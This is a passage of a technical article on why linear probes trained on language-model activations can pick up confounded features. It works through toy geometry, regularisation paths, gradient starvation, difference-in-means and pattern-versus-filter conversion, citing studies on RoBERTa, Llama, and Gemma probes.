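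The theorem also makes several idealised assumptions, each of which rules out a simpler reason for failure. The concept features must separate the classes perfectly and have the same distribution in training and use. The confound may take only two values in training, and the concept features must be independent of it among examples with the same label. The concept and the confound must also lie along perpendicular directions. If one coordinate instead contained their sum, it could predict the label perfectly in training, and a max-margin classifier would use it along with the pure concept coordinate.

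### Why a small tilt increases the margin

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove a weaker result from fewer assumptions in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Their clean probe is the max-margin classifier that uses only the concept features, and its margin points are the training examples closest to its boundary. Their lemma states that if some direction in the remaining features gives the right label for all of these margin points, even if it mislabels other examples, the max-margin probe on all the features will give the remaining features some weight. The lemma still assumes that the activations are frozen and centred on zero, and that the concept features separate the classes perfectly and have their own coordinates.

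The proof tilts the clean probe by a small angle θ towards the helpful direction without changing its length. The concept's contribution to the closest margins is multiplied by cos θ, a loss of roughly θ²/2. The other features add an amount proportional to sin θ, which is roughly θ and therefore much larger than θ²/2 when the angle is small enough. At one degree, the concept's contribution falls by only 0.015 percent, while the other features add 1.7 percent of what they would add at 90 degrees. Examples farther from the boundary may lose some margin, but they start with more. The tilted probe therefore has a larger minimum margin than the clean one.

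Kumar and colleagues show that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient when the concept has only one dimension. This explains the four-point case. All four points are equally close to the clean probe's boundary, and language predicts the wrong label for two of them, so tilting the boundary would not help. With the weak passages included, the margin points are all Spanish code or English prose, and language predicts the correct label for all of them.

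The condition is easy to meet in thousands of dimensions. A clean probe with a one-dimensional concept may have only one or two margin points, and the other features will nearly always contain a direction that classifies them correctly. The lemma therefore applies widely, but it doesn't show whether the probe tilts by one degree or seventy. Puli and colleagues raise the same problem with the earlier work by Nagarajan and colleagues, and give an example in which the confound has a positive weight but the classifier gets every test example right.

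### Using a tilted probe to remove a concept

Even a small tilt in a probe's direction w can do harm when researchers use the probe to erase a concept from a network. In null-space projection, they train a probe for the unwanted concept, subtract each activation's component along w, and repeat until a new probe can no longer detect the concept. If w also points partly along another feature, the subtraction damages that feature too.

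Projecting out the direction of the probe w = (1, 3), trained on the perfectly confounded data, sends Spanish code and English prose to the origin, so they can no longer be distinguished. But English code moves to (1.8, −0.6) and Spanish prose to (−1.8, 0.6), which a new probe can easily tell apart. A researcher who wanted to erase code and keep language would have lost the language difference between Spanish code and English prose, without removing the code difference between English code and Spanish prose.

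Kumar and colleagues tested this on text, mostly with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. They first trained classifiers for a main task on data in which the unwanted concept never varied. The classifiers therefore did not use the concept, and removing it should have changed nothing. In one task, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Null-space projection eventually reduced this classifier to guessing at every agreement rate above 0.5 that they tried. On two sets of tweets, where the unwanted concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60 percent.

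Stopping early did not solve the problem. On artificial sentences with an agreement rate of 0.8, by the time accuracy on the main task started to drop, changing the unwanted concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The original classifier had not used this concept, but the projection had mixed it into the features the classifier relied on.

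These experiments also undermine amnesic probing, a method for finding out which concepts a network uses. The method erases a concept by null-space projection and counts a drop in performance as evidence that the network was using it. With a tilted probe, performance can drop even if the network never used the concept.

Adversarial removal, which trains a network to make the probe fail, did not work reliably either. On the contradiction task, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that depended on the agreement rate, because the probe can predict the unwanted concept about that well from main-task features alone. Probe accuracy therefore can't show whether the concept itself is gone.

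### Memorising the conflict cases

Puli and colleagues argue that a max-margin probe can follow the confound so closely that it gets most conflict cases wrong, which the arguments so far do not show. Their reason is that the probe can memorise the few conflict cases in its training data.

In the simulation, the concept is ±1, the confound is ±10, and the other 298 coordinates are random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier trained with the logistic loss on 1,000 examples at ρ = 0.9 classified every training example correctly, and after 50,000 passes through the data its loss was around one billionth. But on new data with ρ = 0.1, its accuracy was under 40 percent. It got about 90 percent of the new examples right when the confound agreed with the concept, but only about 30 percent when the two conflicted.

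The classifier had fitted the conflict cases in its training data by using their noise. This is possible because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. The dot product of one example's noise with itself is about 300, but with another example's noise it is typically about 17 in size, and as often negative as positive. Adding a small multiple of one example's noise to w (or subtracting it if the label is −1) therefore raises that example's margin a lot and barely changes the others.

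Suppose only one of the 1,000 examples is a conflict case. Let w ignore the concept, let the confound contribute β to the agreeing margins and −β to the conflict case, and let γ be the multiple of the conflict case's noise that we add. Among 999 agreeing examples, the unluckiest will lose about 56γ. We then need

300γ − β ≥ 1 for the conflict case,

β − 56γ ≥ 1 for the unluckiest agreeing example.

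The solution is γ ≈ 0.008 and β ≈ 1.5, which gives a w of length about 0.2. A w that uses only the concept has length 1. The max-margin classifier is the shortest w that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so its weight on the concept is at most about 0.2. That is far too little to give the agreeing examples margins of 1, so most of their margin must come from the confound.

The running example behaves in much the same way if the activations have 4,000 dimensions. Given 1,000 passages, one of them a conflict case, a probe that ignores code and memorises the exception needs a w of length about 0.5, while one that ignores language needs a length of at least about 1. A single piece of English code fixed the probe in the four-point case, but here the probe can memorise it.

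Memorising conflict cases becomes harder as they accumulate, because their noise vectors start to interfere with each other. The difficulty depends mainly on the number of conflict cases relative to the number of dimensions, not on their share of the training set. This may be why the effect of the counterexamples in the study of 37 features depended on their number.

The theorem that Puli and colleagues prove makes these conditions explicit. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of conflict cases, d the number of dimensions and B the size of the confound. If n is large enough, k is less than n/10, and

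d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and B > C₂ √(d/k)

for some constants C₁ and C₂, then the confound contributes more to the max-margin classifier's score than the concept does, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n). Its accuracy on new conflict cases is then no better than chance. This can happen even when there are more examples than dimensions, whereas earlier explanations often blamed models with more parameters than examples.

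It is less clear that the theorem explains the simulation. There were about 100 conflict cases, so k was at the limit of n/10. The theorem would also require d to be at least 800C₁, since log(3,000) is about 8. C₁ is an unspecified constant, and d was only 300. The memorising recipe also fails at these numbers. If w includes the noise of all 100 conflict cases, each gains about 300γ on average, but the worst-affected agreeing example loses about 550γ. A better combination of noise might exist, but unfinished training or the choice of optimiser may also have contributed to the poor result. The argument is most convincing when there are far fewer conflict cases than dimensions.

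Giving conflict cases extra weight in the loss is a common remedy, but it can fail. Puli and colleagues point out that reweighting doesn't change the max-margin classifier, because the constraints are the same whatever weight each example has. Discarding some of the agreeing examples does change the constraints and could make the probe rely less on the confound, but a smaller training set makes overfitting more likely.

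### Losses that favour equal margins

Puli and colleagues instead propose changing the loss to favour equal margins. The max-margin classifier only requires the smallest margin to be large enough, so other margins can be far larger. A probe that relies on the confound has large margins on examples where the confound agrees with the label and small margins where it conflicts, and the new loss would penalise this difference.

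A second theorem supports this idea for the simulated data. If there are more examples than dimensions, any w that gives every training example the same positive margin must use the concept alone. Weight on the confound would raise the margins of examples where the confound agrees with the label and lower the rest, and weight on the noise would make the margins vary from example to example.

The researchers tested four such losses. The simplest adds a penalty to the logistic loss for each example,

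log(1 + exp(−y(w·x))) + λ(w·x)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Increasing a margin now stops paying off beyond a certain point. Another of the losses brought accuracy in the simulation close to 100 percent.

They also trained neural networks on three standard data sets, using the accuracy on the worst combination of label and confound as their measure. These are the averages over two runs when nobody had labelled the confound in either the training or the validation data:

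| Data set | Label | Confound | Logistic loss | With squared-score penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | water or land bird | background | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 57.5% | 70.3% |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | mentions of demographic groups | 60.7% | 67.8% |

These gains are substantial, but they come from 2023 experiments on entire networks trained on images and online comments, so they are only indirect evidence about probes.

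The theorem may not apply to probes. With 4,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, infinitely many choices of w give every example a margin of exactly 1, and some of them rely heavily on the confound. The networks in the table also had more parameters than examples, and the penalty still helped, but the theorem does not explain why. Equal margins also cannot help when ρ = 1, because every training example then has the same margin, apart from noise, whichever of the two features the probe uses.

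A more basic difficulty is that the simulated concept is exactly ±1 in every example, while real concepts vary in strength. If a white lie changes the activations less than an outrageous one, a probe for lying that uses only the concept will have unequal margins. A loss that favours equal margins might then lead the probe to use other features to even them out.

### Which assumptions hold for language models

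Some of the assumptions behind these results clearly hold for probes on language models, whose activations are frozen and high-dimensional. Separability is easy to check after training, because a probe that classifies every training example correctly has separated the data.

It's less certain that memorising is as easy with real activations as in the simulations. The calculation with one conflict case assumed equal, independent noise in every direction. But real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the noise of two passages overlaps more than the number of dimensions suggests. If most of the variation lay in 50 directions, a probe with 4,000 weights might memorise only about as easily as one with 50.

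The assumption that concept and confound are independent given the label is also doubtful. For example, Spanish code in a training set may come mainly from beginners' tutorials, and so be simpler than the English code. Language would then predict how strongly a passage shows the concept, which could reduce or increase the geometric skew.

No one has measured the skew itself in this setting, since Nagarajan and colleagues showed their pattern of growing norms on images. To measure r for a probe, researchers would first have to isolate the concept's own directions in the activations, which would require data where the confound is already balanced.

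Few probes come close to the max-margin limit. Most researchers stop training long before a trillion steps or add a noticeable penalty on the length of w, and either choice can leave the probe with a different mixture of concept and confound from the max-margin solution.

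## How training time, regularisation and feature scale change the mixture

Two probes trained by logistic regression on the same examples can disagree on every conflict case. Logistic regression specifies the loss, but not how long to train, how strongly to penalise long weight vectors, or what units to measure the activations in. These choices move the probe along a path that starts at difference in means and, on separable data, ends at the max-margin classifier.

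### From difference in means to max-margin

Each step of gradient descent on the logistic loss adds to w a small multiple of the average, over the training examples, of

p·y·x, where p = 1/(1 + exp(y(w·x))).

Here p is the probability that the current probe gives to the wrong label, so an example pulls on w in proportion to how wrong the probe is about it. If training starts at w = 0, every margin is zero and every p is ½. The first step therefore points along the average of y·x. With balanced classes this is half the difference between the class means, so after one step logistic regression is a difference-in-means probe. (With unequal classes, the step also contains some of the overall average activation, unless one first subtracts that average from every example.)

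A strong penalty has the same effect. An L2 penalty, also called ridge or weight decay, adds (λ/2)|w|² to the average loss. At the minimum, the pull of the examples balances the pull of the penalty:

λw = average of p·y·x.

If λ is very large, w must be very short, so all the margins are close to zero, every p is close to ½, and w again points along the difference in means. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) finds the same limit for ridge estimators, and shows that for one family of Gaussian data a larger penalty always lowers the bound on the error. But that bound is for new data from the training distribution, where relying on a confound does no harm.

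On separable data, logistic regression approaches the other end of the path, the max-margin classifier, as training continues or the penalty shrinks to zero. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie gave a general condition for this to happen as the penalty shrinks, and it also covers the exponential and hinge losses.

The four noiseless points of the running example show how much lies between the two ends. These are the solutions at ρ = 0.9:

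| Penalty λ | Tilt from c towards k | Margin on agreeing examples | Margin on conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66° | 0.33 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 54° | 1.3 | −0.81 |
| 0.1 | 20° | 2.5 | −0.11 |
| 0.01 | 7° | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.001 | 4° | 5.9 | 3.7 |

Every row is logistic regression on the same data. As λ increases further, the tilt approaches 67 degrees, which is the tilt of the difference in means, and as λ goes to zero, the tilt does too. The probe gets the conflict cases wrong when λ is above about 0.09.

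On these four points a weaker penalty is always better, but with many noisy dimensions a probe can memorise the conflict cases, and weakening the penalty no longer leads it to the concept. Puli and colleagues added an L2 penalty to a version of their simulation with 1,000 examples and 800 dimensions. A coefficient of 10⁻⁸ raised accuracy on the reversed test data to about 50 percent, but larger coefficients reduced it below its level without a penalty. Their explanation is that the confound is ten times as large as the concept, so when w has to be short, using the confound and some noise achieves a lower loss than using the concept.

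The two ends of the path can be nearly perpendicular on real activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, found an average cosine of 0.069 (about 86 degrees) between difference-in-means and logistic directions in Llama-3.1-8B. Part of this angle may come from directions in which activations barely vary, so the two probes could still agree on most examples.

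### Why the confound fades so slowly

Nagarajan and colleagues also explain why statistical skew, the part of the confound that gradient descent keeps even on the four points, fades so slowly. They use the exponential loss, exp(−margin), which is easier to solve than the logistic loss and nearly equal to it at large margins.

Suppose the concept and the confound have the same length, and write a and b for their weights. The margin is a + b on agreeing examples and a − b on conflict cases. If training starts at zero with very small steps, then

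a + b = ln(1 + 2ρt) and a − b = ln(1 + 2(1 − ρ)t),

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Both margins grow like ln t, but the conflict cases are always behind because fewer examples pull in their direction. The gap between the two margins is 2b, so b levels off at ½ ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)). This is about 1.1 at ρ = 0.9 and 2.3 at ρ = 0.99. Meanwhile a keeps growing, so b/a fades, but only like 1/ln t, and more slowly the stronger the correlation. The formulas give these values of b/a:

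| Training time t | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the last row takes ten million steps. Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds of the same form for any training set that meets their assumptions and whose concept features have the same distribution in agreeing examples and conflict cases. Changing the loss won't speed this up much. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that with a fixed step size, losses with exponential tails are the fastest in a broad family, and their rate is still 1/log t.

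Statistical skew is mostly a problem for weak examples, very strong correlations and short training. A ratio of 0.30 means that the probe gets a conflict case wrong only if the concept appears at less than 30 percent of its usual strength, or if the confound is more than three times as pronounced as in training. In the running example, where k is three times as long as c, the confound's contribution to the margin soon settles at the same ceiling of ½ ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)). The concept's contribution overtakes it at about t = 3 when ρ = 0.9, but only at nearly t = 500 when ρ = 0.999.

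To isolate the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one with an added confound that agreed with the label and one with a confound that disagreed. They duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplicates don't change which boundary has the largest margin, so any extra reliance on the confound must come from the training process. The networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the confound, for both handwritten digits and photographs. These were small image classifiers from 2020, but the argument about duplicates applies directly to probes.

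Reweighting should help most when training stops early or the penalty is heavy. If each conflict case counts ρ/(1 − ρ) times as much as an agreeing example, the weighted data has an agreement rate of 0.5, so the first gradient step and a heavily penalised probe both point along c. The weights make no difference to the max-margin solution.

### Gradient starvation

A strong confound also slows learning of the concept. Suppose ρ = 1, so that the confound fits every training example. Under the exponential loss, a probe trained on the concept alone would give it a weight of ln(1 + t), or 4.6 at t = 100. Adding the confound from the running example reduces that weight to ln(1 + 10t)/10, or about 0.7. The margins grow so quickly along k that p soon becomes tiny for every example, leaving almost no gradient to increase the weight on c.

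Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this gradient starvation and described it as the more frequent feature of a class slowing the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, instead say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained model's response to the second. They prove that this happens under cross-entropy loss with an L2 penalty when two features of unequal strength are slightly coupled, meaning that they share training examples. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights, which is an approximation for a deep network but exact for a linear probe.

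The theorem's "features" are the main directions of variation in the training data after each example is multiplied by its label, so they don't exactly match the concept and the confound. In the running example at ρ = 0.9, the strongest feature lies about 74 degrees from c, so it is mostly Spanish with some code mixed in. The theorem therefore supports the general mechanism, but it doesn't directly predict how much of the concept a probe will learn.

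In one of their experiments, they trained a small network on two interlocking crescents of points. When a straight line could not separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. A slight shift that opened a narrow straight gap between them was enough to make the network use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

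Conflict cases can counteract starvation because the probe misclassifies them, which keeps their p large. But when there are many dimensions, most of their pull on w is along noise. In the running example with 4,000 dimensions, the noise in one passage has a squared length of about 160, compared with 9 for k and 1 for c. When gradient descent takes a step on a single piece of English code, the noise accounts for about 94 percent of the increase in that passage's margin and the concept for less than 1 percent. The probe can soon classify the passage correctly by its noise, and after that the passage hardly pulls on w. With many conflict cases, the noise partly averages out and the pull along c adds up, which is one more reason their number matters.

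To remedy this, Pezeshki and colleagues penalise the squared score instead of the squared length of w. The penalty discourages large scores, so the strong feature stops growing while there is still some gradient left for the other features. In their analysis, this completely removes the coupling between features. A loss with this penalty is also the simplest of those that Puli and colleagues tested.

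### Large features need little weight

In the running example, a probe that uses only the concept needs a weight of 1 along c to raise a margin by 1, while one that uses only the confound needs a weight of ⅓ along k, because that coordinate is three times as large. A weight vector w of a given length therefore raises the margin more along k than along c, which favours the confound in any method that keeps w short, either with a penalty or by maximising the margin. Short training has a similar effect because the gradient along k is also larger.

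The overall scale of the activations also matters, because multiplying them all by s has the same effect on a penalised probe as dividing λ by s². This leaves the directions of the difference in means and of the max-margin classifier unchanged, but it moves a penalised probe along the path between them. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured an average within-class variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so the same λ would be roughly half a million times weaker in Gemma. They express their regularisation strength, which they add to the covariance, as a multiple of this variance. A similar convention would make the penalties of logistic probes easier to compare.

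A feature can also have large coordinates without separating the classes. Suppose formal passages differ from casual ones by a vector ten times as long as c, but code and prose are equally often formal. Formality then accounts for most of the variance within each class, but its mean is the same in both. Giving it weight would raise half the probe's margins and lower the other half by the same amount, which increases the logistic loss. A discriminative probe, which is trained to tell the classes apart, therefore gains nothing by using formality, however large it is. A method that looks for high-variance directions would find it first. In a small training set, however, formality may happen to correlate with the label and become a confound.

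### Standardising, whitening and principal components

Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this before fitting logistic probes so that a few high-variance coordinates don't dominate the choice of penalty. It then divides each trained weight by the same standard deviation to get a direction in the original activation space. Skipping this last step gives a different direction, which is easy to overlook when comparing probes.

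In the running example, standardising shrinks the confound to almost exactly the size of the concept. A heavily penalised probe trained at ρ = 1 then gets about 57 percent of conflict cases wrong instead of nearly all of them. But this works only because c and k each have their own coordinate. In a real network, both directions are spread over thousands of coordinates, and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation may barely change their relative lengths.

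Whitening rotates and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates correlate. It depends on the data, but not on how features line up with coordinates. At ρ = 1 the only large variation in the running example is along c + k. Whitening shrinks this direction without separating c from k, and the probe, expressed in the original coordinates, still points along c + k. Separating the two features requires conflict cases, or other data in which they vary separately.

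Another option is to train the probe on only the top principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. This makes it harder for the probe to memorise conflict cases, since it may have 50 weights instead of 4,000. However, it also discards any concept that changes the activations only a little. In the running example, with ρ = 0.9 and a single component kept, every probe would lie about 74 degrees from c.

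Some estimators give each example the same score after any invertible rescaling of the features, including standardising and whitening. If the classes overlap, logistic regression without a penalty has a single best w, and after rescaling, a matching w gives every example the same score and therefore the same loss. Linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance, has the same property. Rescaling some coordinates more than others does change the result for difference in means, max-margin classifiers, penalised probes and probes stopped early. Discarding principal components can change the result for all of these methods, because it removes information.

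### Probes that agree on labels and differ in weights

An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. Researchers use it to find a small set of neurons that seem responsible for a behaviour. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) showed in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* that, on separable data, the L1 solution also approaches a max-margin classifier as the constraint loosens, but with the length of w measured by the L1 norm.

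The choice between L1 and L2 regularisation makes a big difference when features are correlated. In the running example at ρ = 1, an L1 probe needs 1 unit of weight to reach a margin of 1 if it uses only the concept, and ⅓ if it uses only the confound, Spanish. It therefore puts all its weight on Spanish, while the L2 probe used both. If the two features had the same length, every split between them would need the same total weight, and chance differences between training examples would determine which one the probe used.

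In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects real claims about neurons. They trained L1 probes on 348,160 neuron measurements from Gemma 3 4B to separate questions the model always answered correctly from those it always got wrong. Across three question sets the probes selected 22 neurons, 19 of which correlated above 0.7 with a neuron the probe had not selected. When the researchers refitted the probes on resampled data, the average overlap between two selections was 0.45 to 0.69, measured as shared neurons divided by neurons in either selection. At most a quarter of the selected neurons were also among the top neurons of an L2 probe. The probes detected wrong answers very well on one question set and only a little above chance on another. The selected neurons therefore carry a real signal, but many other neurons carry it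 too.

L2 probes spread their weight over correlated features, but their weights can depend heavily on the penalty. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes to predict whether Gemma-2-9B would answer "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of more specific features, to find the features each probe weighted most. Training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent at every penalty they tried, but of the unpenalised probe's top 30 features, only about 23 were still in the top 30 with a weak penalty, 18 with a stronger one and 4 with the strongest. They concluded that "the features the probe relies on" has no clear meaning for such a probe until someone fixes the penalty, and they used a different kind of truth direction for their main analysis. Probes with nearly equal training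 accuracy can therefore have very different weights, though the comparison doesn't show that any of these probes had learned a confound.

Tuning the penalty on held-out data only partly solves this. Gao and colleagues compared accuracy, averaged across layers, in 36 combinations of model and data set. Tuning raised it by an average of 3.5 percentage points over a fixed penalty and 7.2 points over difference in means. Tuning also made the direction more stable than a fixed penalty did. When they dropped a random fifth of the examples and retrained, the typical cosine between two directions was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without, though difference in means was more stable than either. But rare conflict cases have little effect on held-out accuracy. At ρ = 0.99, tuning would select a penalty that improved accuracy on the other cases by two points even if the probe then failed every conflict case.

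### What to report

"We trained a logistic probe" is too little information to reproduce a direction. A paper should give the type and strength of the penalty, the scaling of the activations, and the number of principal components if it uses them. The convention for the penalty also matters. In scikit-learn, a constant C multiplies the summed loss, so in the notation used here λ = 1/(nC) for n examples, and the same C is a weaker penalty on a larger data set. With 1,000 examples, C = 0.01 means λ = 0.1, which gets the conflict cases in the four-point table wrong, and C = 1 means λ = 0.001, which gets them right.

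For a probe with little or no penalty, the optimiser, learning rate, number of steps and stopping rule largely determine where on the path it ends up. It also helps to state whether the probe separates the training data and how many examples and dimensions there were. Anyone who interprets the weights should refit the probe on resampled data and report how much the direction or the selected neurons change. Even a stable direction may be a mixture, so researchers who know of a possible confound should also report how many conflict cases the training data contained and the probe's accuracy on new conflict cases at several penalties, not only the chosen one.

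## What a difference-in-means probe absorbs and what it ignores

The direction of a difference-in-means probe depends only on the two class averages, since the method has no penalty, learning rate or stopping rule. We can therefore calculate the direction exactly for the running example at any agreement rate.

### How much of the confound gets in

Every code example contributes +c to the average for code. A fraction ρ of these examples are Spanish and contribute +k, and the rest are English and contribute −k, so the confound adds ρk − (1 − ρ)k = (2ρ − 1)k on average. With enough data the noise averages out. The mean for code is then c + (2ρ − 1)k, and the mean for prose is the same vector with the opposite sign. The probe's direction is therefore

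w = c + (2ρ − 1)k.

The factor 2ρ − 1 is the correlation between the confound and the label. If c and k are at right angles, English code, at c − k, gets a score of

|c|² − (2ρ − 1)|k|².

With lengths 1 and 3 this is 1 − 9(2ρ − 1), which turns negative once ρ passes 5/9, or about 0.556.

| Agreement rate ρ | Direction w | Tilt from c towards k | Score of Spanish code | Score of English code (conflict) |
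|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55 | (1, 0.3) | 17° | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | (1, 0.6) | 31° | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.75 | (1, 1.5) | 56° | 5.5 | −3.5 |
| 0.9 | (1, 2.4) | 67° | 8.2 | −6.2 |
| 1 | (1, 3) | 72° | 10 | −8 |

At ρ = 0.6, a correlation few people would worry about, the probe gets more than 99.9 percent of conflict cases wrong. A longer k both gets more weight in w and moves each new example further, so a feature three times as long as the concept does as much harm at ρ = 0.556 as one of equal length does at ρ = 1. A balanced feature gets no weight, however long it is.

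Conflict cases in the training data help this estimator only in proportion to their share. With 1,000 perfectly confounded passages, it takes 800 added conflict cases to lower ρ to 0.556, whereas a single conflict case was enough for the max-margin classifier on four noiseless points. Researchers who know about the confound can instead weight the averages of the four groups equally, which gives an effective ρ of 0.5, though the averages for the small groups will be noisy.

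This failure shows up in the training accuracy. Difference in means isn't optimized to classify the training examples correctly, and at ρ = 0.9 it gets only 90 percent of them right, while a probe along c would get nearly all of them right. If a logistic probe does much better than difference in means on the same data, a confound is one possible reason.

### Chance correlations in small samples

Balanced features get exactly zero weight only with unlimited data. Suppose that reading difficulty moves activations along its own direction with a standard deviation of 10, and that code and prose are equally difficult on average. With 100 passages per class, each class mean has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1 along this direction, and the difference between the two means has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4. The concept gap, 2c, has length 2, so an error of typical size would tilt the probe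 by about 35 degrees.

The probe does worse than this angle suggests, because new passages also vary in difficulty. An error of 1.4 multiplied by a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 adds noise of about 14 to a score whose signal is ±2, so the probe is right about 56 percent of the time. In general, with n examples per class, a nuisance feature with standard deviation σ adds noise of about σ²√(2/n) to the score. Reducing that noise to half the signal here would take 20,000 passages per class.

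Small noise spread over many dimensions can tilt the probe just as far with almost no loss of accuracy. If the activations have 4,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each, the errors from 100 passages per class add up to a vector about 1.8 long, which tilts the probe by about 42 degrees. But new passages have a standard deviation of only 0.2 along that vector, so if we leave aside the language of the passages, the probe still misclassifies only about one in 10,000. Two probes trained on separate samples would have a cosine of only about 0.56, but both would classify new passages accurately.

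Agreement between samples is therefore an imperfect guide to quality, but it shows how much a direction depends on the particular examples. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted directions on two halves of a set of topics and compared them. For English text in one model, using the last token, the mean differences from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.86, and the logistic weights had 0.52. For Yoruba, the figures were 0.11 and roughly zero. The study did not try other regularization penalties or layers chosen for the stability of the logistic probes, so the comparison may favor the mean difference. Still, a similarity of 0.11 is reason to doubt that the mean difference in Yoruba identifies a single direction for the concept.

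Matched pairs protect well against chance correlations. As *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels whatever the two share. If the code and the prose in each pair are equally difficult to read, difficulty contributes nothing to w, even with 100 pairs. Pairing does not help with a property that changes with the label, so length is still a confound if every deceptive answer is longer than its honest partner.

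### A distractor that overlaps with the concept

A second feature can affect a probe even if it has no correlation with the label. Suppose that formal passages have the vector d = (1, 1) added to their activations and casual ones have it subtracted, and that half the code and half the prose is formal. Formality is then a distractor: it varies independently of the label, but its direction is not at right angles to c = (1, 0). If we leave out Spanish, the four groups are:

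| Group | Centre of the cloud | Score with w = (1, 0) | Score with w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal code | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Casual code | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Formal prose | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Casual prose | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so difference in means recovers the concept direction exactly. But the probe is a poor classifier, right only 75 percent of the time, because casual code and formal prose both land on the threshold. The max-margin classifier is (1, −1), 45 degrees from the concept direction. It gives all code a score of +1 and all prose a score of −1, and with the usual noise it misclassifies about one in 4,000 examples. Logistic regression with little or no penalty learns nearly the same direction.

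Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe this situation with truth as the concept, and cite it as a reason to prefer difference in means when the aim is to find the direction itself. The vectors in the table come from a toy example in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017). That paper goes further and concludes that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weight vector. If d rotates, w has to rotate with it to stay at right angles to d. But if the concept were at (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0), the best w would still point along (1, −1) and would only need to be longer. So the weights of an excellent probe may reveal very little about the concept's direction.

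This tilt is not shortcut learning, because the probe subtracts the second feature to remove its interference rather than using it to predict the label. The tilted probe classifies all four groups correctly, so there are no conflict cases to expose. Balancing the data would fix a confound, but this data is already balanced. The tilt even helps if every passage in use is formal, since the tilted probe still scores +1 and −1 while a probe along c does no better than chance on all the prose.

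But the tilted probe breaks if something else changes the second coordinate. Suppose layout didn't vary in the training data but does vary in passages from a new source, where it adds or subtracts (0, 2). Code then scores 1 − 2 = −1 with one layout and 1 + 2 = 3 with the other, and the probe gets half of the new passages wrong. Layout would not affect a probe along c. An out-of-distribution failure therefore doesn't show that a probe learned a confound, because a probe that had learned to cancel a distractor could fail in the same way.

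### Patterns and filters

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) named the two kinds of direction "patterns" and "filters" in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They studied classifiers trained on brain recordings from many channels, such as electrodes. A signal's pattern describes how strongly it appears in each channel, and its filter is the set of weights that best extracts it. In one of their examples, the two classes differ only in channel 1, yet the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice as much weight because the channels share noise that channel 2 helps to cancel. They warn that a surgeon who read large weights as the location of a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

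In a language model, the pattern is the direction along which the network writes a concept, and the filter is the direction from which a probe can best read it. The weights of a logistic or max-margin probe are a filter. The difference in means is the pattern if the concept varies independently of everything else in the data. The pattern and filter point in the same direction if the activations vary equally in every direction within each class.

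Haufe and colleagues also prove that one can convert a filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix Σ of the data:

pattern ∝ Σw.

In the formality example without noise, the rows of Σ are (2, 1) and (1, 1), so multiplying Σ by the filter (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which is c.

This conversion corrects for distractors but not for confounds, and it can even bring a confound back. The product Σw is the covariance between the activations and the probe's score, so it includes anything that correlates with the score. In the Spanish example at ρ = 0.9, a probe with w = (1, 0) gives Spanish no weight, and its score is y plus noise. Spanish correlates with y in this data, so the conversion gives (1, 2.4), the confounded difference-in-means direction again.

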